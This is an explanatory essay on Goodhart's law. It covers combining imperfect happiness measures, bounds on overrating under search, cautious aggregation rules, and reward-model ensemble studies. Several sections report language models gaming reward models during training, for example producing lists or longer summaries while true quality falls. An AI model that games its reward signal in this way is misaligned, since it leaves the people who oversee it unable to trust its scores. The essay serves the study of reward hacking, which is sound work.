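Four measures are worth 4 independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.6 if their errors correlate at 0.5, and only 1.08 if they correlate at 0.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand measures are worth less than 2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies these formulas to panels of AI models that grade text. It cites a panel of nine models from seven families that was worth about two independent votes, which by the formula implies an error correlation of about 0.44.

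Suppose each measure's errors vary as much as the real effects do across the city's programmes for lonely residents. With one measure, the city can expect half of the top-ranked programme's apparent advantage to be real. Averaging four measures raises that fraction to 0.8 if their errors are unrelated, but only to 0.62 if the errors correlate at 0.5.

The city cannot calculate ρ from its data, because ρ describes the errors and the city sees only the scores. Two measures that both track happiness will correlate even if their errors are unrelated. If the city's measures correlate at 0.75, the errors may have the same variance as the real effects and correlate at 0.5, in which case four measures are worth 1.6. The measures would also correlate at 0.75 if the errors were unrelated and had a third of the variance of the real effects, but four measures would then be worth 4. Afrin and Shihab prove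 in general that the scores cannot determine the shared error. Adding any quantity that averages zero across the options to each option's true value, and subtracting it from the error in every measure, changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. To estimate ρ, a builder therefore needs an anchor, meaning evidence about well-being from outside the composite, because disagreement among the measures depends only on the errors they don't share.

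### Searching through more options

The variance describes the error on a typical option, but an optimizer chooses the option with the highest score, which is likely to have an unusually large error in its favour. Let *v* be the variance of the average error and *K* the number of options. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the composite overrates the winner by at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the *K* options. It assumes light-tailed errors, which means that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve with variance *v*. Under that assumption, the average of the largest error is at most log *K*/λ + λ*v*/2 for any positive number λ, and setting λ to √(2 log *K*/*v*) makes this as small as possible. With σ = 1, the bound takes these values:

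| Composite | Effective number | *K* = 100 | *K* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Four measures, ρ = 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Four measures, ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited measures, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Four measures, ρ = 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The bound is 3.0 both for a city with one measure and 100 options and for a city with unlimited half-correlated measures and 10,000 options. If a city adds more half-correlated measures but also considers a hundred times as many options, the extra options can cancel the entire benefit of the extra measures.

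The winner is usually overrated by less than the bound, because its high score reflects real merit as well as luck. If real effects and errors both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the best-scoring of 100 programmes on four measures with ρ = 0.5 is about 1.2 steps worse than it looks, half of what the bound allows. Its real effect is about 2.0. Choosing by one measure would give a real effect of about 1.8, compared with about 2.2 for four measures with unrelated errors and 2.5 for a perfect measure. Searching 10,000 programmes instead of 100 increases the overrating to 1.9, but also the winner's real effect to 3.0, so searching more programmes still helps as long as the errors follow this pattern.

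The simulations in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* are consistent with this. They cover 120 combinations of one to eight measures, two to 32 options and error correlations from 0 to 0.9, with 50,000 simulated choices for each. The winner's average overrating was at most 56 per cent of its bound. Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss, meaning how much worse the winner is than the best available option, at twice the bound for overrating. The average loss was at most 12 per cent of that. The simulated errors were normally distributed by design, so the simulations check the mathematics and the code but give no evidence about how real measures behave.

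Errors in real data can break the assumption of light tails, as the five-step typing errors did in the first section. Averaging four measures cuts each such error to 1.25 steps, which is still more than the largest real effect, one step. At the same rate of one typing error per thousand reports, about forty of ten thousand programmes will have an error in one of their four measures, and one of those forty will have the highest average.

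The bound also requires the errors on the options that the optimizer finds to behave like the errors from which the builder estimated *v*. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to an optimizer that learns from earlier scores as it searches, but only if the errors stay as well behaved after everything it has learned. If that condition fails, they exclude a system that training keeps changing in response to the scores. The condition does not hold at all in an extremal failure, such as the patients with pathological laughter, because the errors there are nothing like the errors among ordinary people.

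Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that drops the tail assumption and relies only on the scores having a fixed range. They tested it on school mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance. The estimate was about 0.02, but the allowance for having so few pairs was about 0.6, so the guarantee was no better than the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. Few happiness studies have that much independent evidence to check against.

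### Averaging AI graders

Afrin and Shihab also audited real measures, though these were measures of text. They used reward models, which developers train to score an AI system's answers as a human judge would. In their first audit, two small language models each wrote up to 32 answers to every question, and the researchers selected the answer with the highest average score from a panel of reward models. They used a reward model outside all the panels as a stand-in for true quality.

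A panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single reward model, it reduced overrating of the winning answer by a third for one answer-writing model and by almost half for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one fell by only 10 and 16 per cent. Averaging can therefore make scores more accurate without improving the choice much. The figure of 1.5 depends on the stand-in for true quality. Random errors in the stand-in look like errors shared by the whole panel, which makes the effective number seem too low. Mistakes that the stand-in shares with the panel disappear from the comparison, which makes the effective number seem too high.

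The second audit used school mathematics problems with known answers, so it needed no stand-in. Five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was right. The plain average of the five models picked a right answer for 12 problems, and the model that had done best on separate practice problems picked one for 9. Across all possible panels, five models together did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging therefore helped a little, but it still picked a wrong answer for 32 of the 44 problems that had a right one. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the audit was a hard and narrow test.

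### Choosing the weights

A builder who knows how noisy each measure is can do better than a plain average. If the errors are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to one divided by each error's variance. For example, if a questionnaire has an error variance of 1 and a friend's rating has 2, the questionnaire gets two thirds of the weight. The variance of the average error is then 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights.

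When the measures' errors are correlated, the same reasoning can give one measure a negative weight. Suppose the first measure has an error variance of 1, the second has an error variance of 4, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The combination with the least error takes 1.33 times the first measure and subtracts 0.33 times the second, because subtracting the worse measure cancels some of the error they share. But this combination is a bad target for optimization. If the second measure counts smiles, an optimizer can raise the composite by making people smile less. A builder who expects the composite to be optimized should keep the weights at zero or above, which in this case means dropping the second measure.

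A safer improvement is to group measures that probably share errors, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose three measures track how often someone uses an app, with errors that correlate at 0.9, and a fourth, a report of enjoyment, has an unrelated error. With equal weights, the four are equivalent to 1.7 independent measures. Giving half the weight to the usage group and half to the report raises this to 2.1. It also keeps the usage measures from outweighing the report.

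Even a precise measure may need a lower weight if it is easy to manipulate. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, models this problem for credit scores and similar ratings. The person being scored can push each measure above its natural level, but the effort required rises with the square of the push. In this model, if a district ranks schools by a composite happiness score that gives the pupil survey a weight *b*, a head teacher will coach pupils until the effort of adding another point outweighs the gain. This happens at *b* × δ points, where δ is that head's ability to distort the survey. The coaching then adds *b*²δ to the school's score. Halving the weight therefore halves the contribution of real differences between schools but cuts the contribution of coaching to a quarter.

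The average ease of manipulating a measure matters less than how much that ease varies between people. If all heads are equally good at coaching, every school's survey rises by the same amount and the district can subtract it. If some coach well and others can't, the district cannot tell a happy school from a well-coached one. Ball finds that a measure should lose more weight the more the ability to distort it varies. It should also lose more if its natural level is very informative, because it would otherwise carry a large weight and attract the most distortion. Other measures gain weight to keep the score right on average. These results assume that scoring rules are linear and that the ability to distort is unrelated to true quality. The second assumption would fail if the worst-run schools had the most practice at coaching.

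Low weights are hard to maintain. Once the district reduces the weight on the survey, heads coach less, the answers become more trustworthy, and officials have a reason to raise the weight again. In Ball's model, an intermediary prevents this by fixing the weights in advance and giving officials only the combined score, so they can't reweight its parts. If officials can commit to a decision rule in advance, the best weights are lower still. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* compares the best rule a designer can commit to with the rule that is optimal for the data it produces, which repeated adjustment may reach. The committed rule gives less weight to manipulable data. So a district that refits its weights every year to the latest results may drift towards the worse rule, and one that publishes every component encourages its readers to do the same.

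Equal weights don't have to be estimated. In the mathematics audit, weights fitted to the reward models' errors picked a right answer for 13 of 120 problems, against 12 for the plain average. None of the other rules that Afrin and Shihab tried differed reliably from the average either. Fitted weights need a good estimate of how the errors correlate, and an anchor for happiness will rarely be good enough to provide it. Equal weights are not neutral, though, because their effect depends on how each measure is scaled. If the people in the calibration study all slept about equally well, dividing by that small spread makes an extra half hour of sleep count as a huge gain. Some governments avoid the statistical problem by taking weights from citizens' stated preferences.

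### What no weights can repair

So far, every measure has tracked the whole of happiness with some error. But a measure may track only part of what makes a life go well, and some parts may have no measure at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people value, with limited resources to divide among them. An optimizer keeps improving a score that covers only some of these attributes.

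Suppose a person's well-being is the sum of four attributes: enjoyment, company, purpose and freedom. None can fall below 0, and limited time and money keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best possible life has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The person starts with 4.5 of each, for a total of 18. The composite averages perfect measures of enjoyment and company. At first the optimizer uses spare resources, raising both to about 5.5 and the total to 19.9. After that, it can raise the composite only by taking resources from purpose and freedom. It ends with about 7.1 each of enjoyment and company and no purpose or freedom, and the total falls to 14.1. Different weights would change the split between enjoyment and company but would still leave purpose and freedom at 0. Adding a perfect measure of purpose to the composite raises the final total to 17.3, still below the starting 18.

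Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the score rises with each attribute it covers and the optimizer settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a covered one, which would raise the score. In their example, a system that recommends posts can affect advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the score covers, optimizing it for long enough reduces the total across all four.

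They also prove a stronger result, that optimization eventually takes well-being below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the first condition is both too weak and too strong. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and a score that covers only happiness. The condition holds, and optimization ends with a total value of about 4.25. A world that started with 3 of each ends up worse off, but one that started with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, because beauty had little room to fall. The condition is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible point, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm on such a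 scale too.

Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that any state in which it falls to its minimum is worse than the present one, whatever improves elsewhere. Given the first theorem, this condition is enough for optimization to leave things worse than they were. It holds in the example with four attributes, because the best possible total without freedom is 17.3 and the person started with 18. For anything the composite leaves out, a builder can ask whether gains elsewhere could make up for losing it completely. If they couldn't, the composite becomes dangerous under enough optimization pressure. The theorem describes only where the process ends, so it can't be used to work out how much pressure that takes.

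In the model behind the variance formula, a missing attribute such as freedom is a shared error, since every measure overrates a life without it. The search bound does not protect against this error, because it assumes that errors arise by chance, and here the optimizer creates the error by moving resources away from the missing attribute. A general question such as the Cantril ladder may help, because respondents can consider things that nobody thought to list. But it helps only to the extent that people notice the loss and report it, and its weight in the average must be large enough for their answers to outweigh the gains on the other measures.

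Even a composite that covers every attribute can give bad results if its weights are wrong. In the example, a composite of all four attributes that gives enjoyment twice the weight of the others leads to a final total of 18.9, close to the best. With four times the weight, the total is 16.1, below the starting point. Small errors in the weights do little harm here because raising any one attribute gets steadily harder. If the person instead had a fixed number of hours to divide, and each hour raised one attribute by the same amount, maximizing a weighted average would mean putting every hour into the attribute with the largest weight, however small its lead.

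Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider all the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They prove that for any such state, including the worst, some composite that rises with every attribute leads an optimizer there. In their example, a system buys ingredients for a restaurant where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter, and one such composite sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They note that they have shown only that harmful composites exist, not how likely a builder is to end up with one. A composite that covers every attribute does at least prevent pure waste, because the optimizer will not give up some of one attribute unless it gains some of another.

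Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the composite as the world changes. At each step, a person works out which attribute would now add the most to well-being per unit of resources and which would add the least. The composite covers just those two, and the optimizer holds everything else constant. Repeating this in small enough steps leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true well-being, and that anyone who could do that wouldn't need proxies. A cruder version requires less measurement, since a city doesn't need to put a number on freedom to reject programmes that restrict residents' choices, but it works only if someone has thought of freedom.

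## Taking the lowest score and other cautious rules

When a composite averages its measures, a large gain on one can make up for losses on all the others. A head teacher who coaches pupils well enough on their survey answers can raise a school's composite even if the pupils sleep worse and smile less. Cautious rules limit how much a single high score can raise the composite. They help most against extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the world out of the range where a measure tracked well-being. This is because different measures often stop working at different points. For example, laughter no longer indicates happiness in patients with pathological laughter, but they can still say how they feel.

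### How the rules work

The minimum rule gives an action the lowest score that any measure gives it. Suppose measure *j* gives the score *v* + *e*ⱼ, where *v* is the action's true value and *e*ⱼ is the measure's error. The minimum is never higher than any of the scores, so if at least one error is zero or negative, the minimum is at most *v*. An optimizer can therefore get an overrated action past the rule only by finding one that every measure overrates. However, a good action can lose because a single measure underrates it.

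The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of measures is even. It ignores how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, so one wildly wrong score barely moves it. It fails when about half or more of the measures are wrong in the same direction.

A third rule takes the mean score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the measures. The penalty is usually the standard deviation or variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight that the builder chooses. An action that one measure rates far above the others then loses points, even if its average is high.

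The builder can also define a set of plausible proxies, give each action the lowest score it gets from any of them, and choose the action with the highest result. If the set contains every weighted average of the measures with no negative weights, the lowest average puts all its weight on the lowest measure, so this is the minimum rule. A smaller set, such as all averages that give each measure between 10 and 40 per cent of the weight, is less strict.

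If an error adds the same amount to every measure, the mean, the median and the minimum all rise by that amount, and the standard deviation doesn't change. So the cautious rules can't remove shared error, and neither can averaging, as the variance formula showed.

### An invented example

Suppose a service can do one of four things for a lonely resident. It scores each by self-report, behaviour, physiology and brain signal, all in the same units, with 0 meaning no change. The numbers are invented, including the true benefit, which no real service could observe.

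| Action | Self-report | Behaviour | Physiology | Brain signal | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with sleep | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A friend's visit | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Coaching the person's answers | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Direct brain stimulation | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

The rules turn these into the following scores:

| Action | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
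|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with sleep | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| A friend's visit | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Coaching the person's answers | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.43 | 0.0 |
| Direct brain stimulation | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 2.0 |

If stimulation is not available, the mean picks coaching, which does no good. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation both pick help with sleep. The worst average with weights between 10 and 40 per cent also picks sleep, but narrowly, with a score of 0.78 against 0.74 for the visit. The median picks the visit, which is the best action. The visit does badly on the minimum because a quiet afternoon with a friend hardly changes the resident's physiology.

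The median does best here partly because coaching distorts only one measure. If the coach also taught the resident to smile, and the behaviour score rose from 0.6 to 3.0, coaching would win with a median of 1.6, though its minimum would still be 0.

Once stimulation is available, every rule picks it, although it is the only action that does harm. Each of the four measures overrates it by at least 3 points. A heavier penalty on the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. Sleep overtakes stimulation only when the weight exceeds 5.5, but at any weight above about 4, sleep scores below doing nothing, which has a score of 0 and no disagreement. A penalty on the variance with a weight above 7 would work, but only because stimulation happens to raise the measures unevenly. If it raised each of them by 2.75, the penalty would be zero.

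### Why heavy-tailed errors make it worse

An extreme score can come from an exceptional action or from an exceptional error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which a distribution is heavy-tailed if

*e*^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*) grows without limit as *x* grows, for every *t* > 0.

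In other words, the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose real effects follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*⁴ when *x* is large. The chance of a real effect above 10 is then less than one in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 10 is one in 10,000. Nearly every programme that scores 10 or more therefore has an ordinary real effect and a huge error.

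Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a city that keeps only programmes scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the programmes that pass falls back to the average of all programmes, which is no better than choosing at random. If the errors have very light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the programmes that pass keeps rising.

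A builder would have to know how the errors vary with true well-being as well as how large they can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which large errors tend to go with low true value. Optimization then drives the goal towards zero, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found for heavy-tailed errors, but the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

When errors are independent across measures, the minimum rule is very effective against heavy tails. The chance that four measures all overrate an action by more than *x* is the fourth power of the chance that one does. At one typing error per thousand reports, about forty of the city's ten thousand programmes had an error in one measure, enough to distort the average. The median is badly wrong only if at least two measures have errors, and the expected number of such programmes is 0.06. The minimum is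 badly inflated only if all four do, and the expected number is one hundred-millionth. But if one clerk copies all four figures from the same sheet and reads the wrong line once per thousand programmes, about ten programmes will have errors in every measure, and none of the rules will catch them.

Most happiness questions have a limited range of answers, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the particular failure they describe. On the Cantril ladder, no error can exceed ten steps. But an error of that size would still be far larger than the effect most programmes can achieve, so a builder should compare the largest possible errors with the largest plausible effects.

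Nobody can measure the errors without knowing true well-being, but the distribution of the scores provides indirect evidence. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two AI reward models. They also used one of the models to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in most of these tests, and one was ambiguous. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, the best they found scored only modestly above the chat model's usual score.

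Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will make a useful proxy harmful. They call for a limit on optimization. The same difficulty applies to happiness, since an optimizer may choose a programme unlike any the builder has checked.

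### Traps in using the minimum

Taking the minimum means comparing scores across measures, so the measures need a common zero and a common scale. Suppose the service in the example sets the zero for brain signals one point higher, perhaps because it calibrated the scanner on people who were already relaxed. Every brain score falls by 1 and every action's mean falls by 0.25, so the ranking by mean stays the same. But the minimum for help with sleep is now −0.4 and the minimum for the visit is 0, so the minimum rule switches from sleep to the visit, even though neither action has changed. Afrin and Shihab point out that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify comparing them across measures. They say that if the raw scores lack a meaningful scale, the builder has to fit one against a common outside target.

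The minimum is also strongly affected by the noisiest measure. Suppose an action has a true effect of 1, three measures have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a brain scan has errors with a standard deviation of 2. The scan will read below zero about 31 per cent of the time, and the minimum will then be below zero whatever the other measures show. The mean of the four is below zero only about 3 per cent of the time.

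Adding measures can make this worse. Suppose an action has a true effect of 1 and every measure has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single measure gives the action a negative score about 16 per cent of the time. With four measures, at least one score is negative half of the time, and with ten, 82 per cent of the time. Adding measures makes an average more accurate, but it makes the minimum rule more likely to reject a good action.

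Even a precise measure may miss a real good. Contentment has no obvious facial expression, so a minimum rule that includes smiles will reject actions that make people content. A builder can reduce this problem by using low scores only to exclude actions. In the example, the service could reject any action that fails to raise every measure and rank the rest by mean score. That excludes coaching, which leaves physiology at 0, and picks the visit. Each measure then needs only a sensible minimum score. However, noisy measures still exclude good actions, and stimulation still passes.

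### The reward-model experiments of 2023

The main experiments on these rules used reward models instead of happiness measures. Training a language model to maximize a reward model's score often improves its answers at first and then makes them worse while the score keeps rising.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) set up experiments to observe this. A large reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true goal. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train five much smaller reward models on the same data but with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25 per cent of the choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. They then optimized the combined score either by picking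 the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward.

When the optimizer picked the highest-scoring answer, combining the models improved final quality over a single model by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean score eventually gave worse results as the optimizer searched through more answers, while the two cautious rules, taking the minimum and penalizing variance, did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in quality but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which held back performance.

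These results support caution, but the five models in each group were near copies of one another, and another AI model defined the true goal. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and a more varied set of models. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare groups whose members were pretrained separately with groups whose members differed only in the last stage of training.

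The separately pretrained groups did better, and the table covers only those, at the largest size. It shows how often the answer picked by each rule beat an unoptimized answer from the language model, according to a larger reward model. The optimizer chose among 64 summaries or 32 chat replies.

| Rule | Summaries | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |
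| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues judged taking the lowest score to be worse overall. But the differences between rules were small, and with the smallest reward models the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries. The larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements as the small ones, so it probably shared some of their errors, and the true gains may have been smaller than measured.

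They also found that the models' scores had no common zero. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers is better, so it can add any constant to all its scores for a question without changing its training results. If two models add different constants, the minimum and the median of their scores are meaningless. The team therefore changed the training to pull the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Anyone who builds happiness measures from comparisons, such as which of two days felt better, will have the same problem.

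The more serious finding was that every member of a group sometimes made the same mistake. In the human judgements on chat replies, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with five averaged models, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training had pushed the answers far from anything in the human judgements, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Even the lowest score is too high in such cases, so using it doesn't solve the problem.

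### What later work has added

Later experiments suggest that greater variety delays this failure without preventing it. *Helping or Herding?* varied only the random seeds, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the scores of four models from different developers and used the result to train one of the four on school mathematics. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment didn't test using the lowest score, which would have failed this way only if all four judges were wrong.

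Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, also compared the cautious rules with the mean, using four reward models with different seeds. On human preferences about helpful answers, the mean chose the preferred answer 55.0 per cent of the time, the minimum 54.8 and the variance penalty 54.6, while a single model chose it 44.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50, so all of these results are poor, but they are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of rule matters less than having several models. The mean also has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking, by bounding how far the average is from the true reward on the answers that the language model gives before optimization.

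Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how accurate a reward model is outside that familiar range. They sorted the answers that a language model produced during reinforcement learning by whether they contained any word choice that the reward model's training data did not support. On pairs of familiar answers, the reward model agreed with a stronger reference model 75.9 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar ones it agreed 58.1 per cent of the time, not far above guessing, and unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. They object that taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement also lowers the scores of good answers in the familiar range. Their own method gives the lowest possible value to unsupported word choices and leaves other values unchanged.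 In their experiments it beat the other methods, including the cautious rules.

A happiness service could adopt the same idea by trusting its composite only for actions similar to those on which it checked the measures. The difficulty is to say how similar is similar enough. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, offer one answer. They suppose that among ordinary actions, the proxy and the true goal have a known correlation *r*. Many different goals fit that description, and they can differ wildly on actions that are rare or absent in ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues calculate how well a way of choosing actions would do under the worst of these goals. The result, measured in standard deviations of the true goal above ordinary behaviour, is

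*r* × *m* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *m*²).

Here *m* is the average proxy score of the chosen actions, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, and *D* measures how far the choices depart from ordinary ones. The first term is the gain expected from the correlation. The second is the largest loss that could come from the part of the goal unrelated to the proxy.

Suppose a service ranks actions by a proxy with normally distributed scores and chooses at random among the best few. If it keeps a fraction *p* of all actions, *D* is 1/*p* − 1. With *r* = 0.9, the guarantee comes out as follows:

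| Actions kept | *m* | *D* | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | 19 | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −1.78 |

Searching harder raises the proxy score in every row of the table, but the guaranteed gain peaks near the top fifth and becomes negative at about the top 4 per cent. The formula also implies that no cut-off of this kind guarantees any gain if *r* is below about 0.6. Self-reports correlate with friends' ratings at about 0.4 and with facial expressions at about 0.3. Both figures are well below 0.6, although they compare proxies with one another and not with happiness itself.

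For an action that never occurs in ordinary behaviour, *D* is infinite and the worst case is unlimited harm. This rule would therefore refuse direct brain stimulation in the invented example, however high its scores, but it would also refuse an effective new therapy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too broad a set of possible goals makes the rule overcautious. One remedy is to allow only goals that are weighted sums of known features, such as infections and disruption in a simulated pandemic.

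They tested both versions in five simulated settings, including traffic control, a pandemic and the training of a language model. Both did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalizes departures from ordinary behaviour, and their true rewards were comparable. In the language-model setting, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only a little and had a poorer worst case. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because that is what it optimizes. When the researchers judged the policies on features the proxy left out, the broad version lost little, but the version restricted to known features did worse. Using the restricted version for happiness would require listing in advance everything that makes a life go well.

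Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose *r*. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose management. The method also depends on estimating how unusual each action is, which they did with a neural network. They found that in the earlier method, a poorly trained network let the optimizer drift into regions that ordinary behaviour rarely or never reached.

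## Checking whether one action can raise every measure

Every rule for combining measures fails against an action that raises all of them, as direct brain stimulation did in the invented four-action example. Such actions are possible because a person's answers, smiles, pulse and brain activity all come from one nervous system, and whatever acts on that system can move them together. Better weights can't fix this, so the builder has to look for such actions before an optimizer finds them.

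### One nervous system, several readings

The causal chain has three layers. A person's circumstances, such as friends, sleep, work and security, affect the state of their nervous system, which produces the measures. The same state can lead someone to say that life is good, smile, and show more activity in the ventral striatum.

An action can change a person's circumstances, his nervous system, or a measure directly. Introducing a lonely man to a choir changes his circumstances and affects the measures over weeks. Giving him a euphoriant, a drug that causes intense good feeling, changes his nervous system within an hour. Coaching his survey answers changes only one measure. A composite of several measures is good at detecting the coaching, because his face and pulse stay the same. It is much worse at distinguishing the choir from the drug, because both affect the measures through his nervous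 system.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach analysed this kind of structure in the 1950s. Two effects of a common cause go together, but they become independent of each other once the cause is fixed. Let *C* be the person's circumstances, *S* the state of the nervous system, and *M*₁ to *M*ⱼ the measures. The three-layer picture then says that

P(*M*₁, …, *M*ⱼ | *S*, *C*) = P(*M*₁, …, *M*ⱼ | *S*).

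The circumstances affect the measures only through the man's state. If a drug and a reunion with an old friend put him in exactly the same state, every measure, and any composite of those measures, behaves the same way after both.

This conclusion is weaker in practice because a real drug rarely produces exactly the same state as a reunion, and a measure may detect the difference. Some measures also depend directly on circumstances. For example, how often a friend telephones depends on the friend as well as on the man's mood.

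A city that set out to relieve loneliness has failed if the drug leaves the man with no more company than before, whatever he feels this afternoon. Someone who thinks happiness is only pleasant feeling may reply that the measures are right, because the drug makes him as happy as the reunion does. On that view, the case against the drug has to rest on what happens after it wears off.

Requiring every measure to rise can even favour actions that work directly on the nervous system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service considers 1,000 actions. Two hundred improve people's circumstances, but only ten of those strongly raise all four kinds of measure, because ordinary good things often don't change the pulse. Five act directly on the nervous system, and four of them strongly raise all four. The rest have little effect or change only one measure. If the service keeps only the actions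 that strongly raise every measure, it is left with 14, including four direct ones. The share of direct actions has risen from 0.5 per cent to 29 per cent, and if they also produce the largest gains, the service will choose one of them.

### Listing the actions and their routes

The builder begins by listing everything the optimizer can do, which usually includes actions nobody wants it to take. A phone service that sends messages can also play people music, tell them what a pharmacy sells, or choose when to ask how they feel. For each action, the builder marks which measures it would raise and whether it would do so by changing the person's circumstances, acting directly on the body or nervous system, or affecting the measurement itself.

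In the table below, "up" means that a measure moves in the direction the builder scores as happier. Here, the builder scores a calmer heart as happier.

| Action | Report | Face | Heart | Reward region | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to a choir | up | up | little change | up | circumstances |
| Quieter bedroom | up | up | up | unclear | circumstances |
| Help with a debt | up | little change | up | unclear | circumstances |
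| Coaching the answers | up | no change | no change | no change | measuring |
| Practising a smile | no change | up | no change | no change | measuring |
| Drug that slows the heart | no change | no change | up | no change | body |
| Euphoriant drug | up | up | often down | up | nervous system |
| Stimulating the reward region | up | up | varies | up | nervous system |

The first six rows are guesses that a builder would start from and then test. The last two draw on the human cases below. The builder looks for an action that raises every measure, or nearly every measure, by some means other than changing the person's circumstances. Stimulation comes closest here, and the euphoriant falls short only on the heart measure.

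Several actions that look harmless can together raise every measure. Coaching, smile practice and the heart drug raise three of the four measures between them without improving anyone's life. A service without a brain scanner would have only those three measures, so it would rate the bundle a great success. Checking every bundle is impractical, since 20 actions can make more than a million. The builder only needs to find, for each measure, one action that raises it by some means other than changing the person's circumstances, and then check whether one person could receive all of these actions at once.

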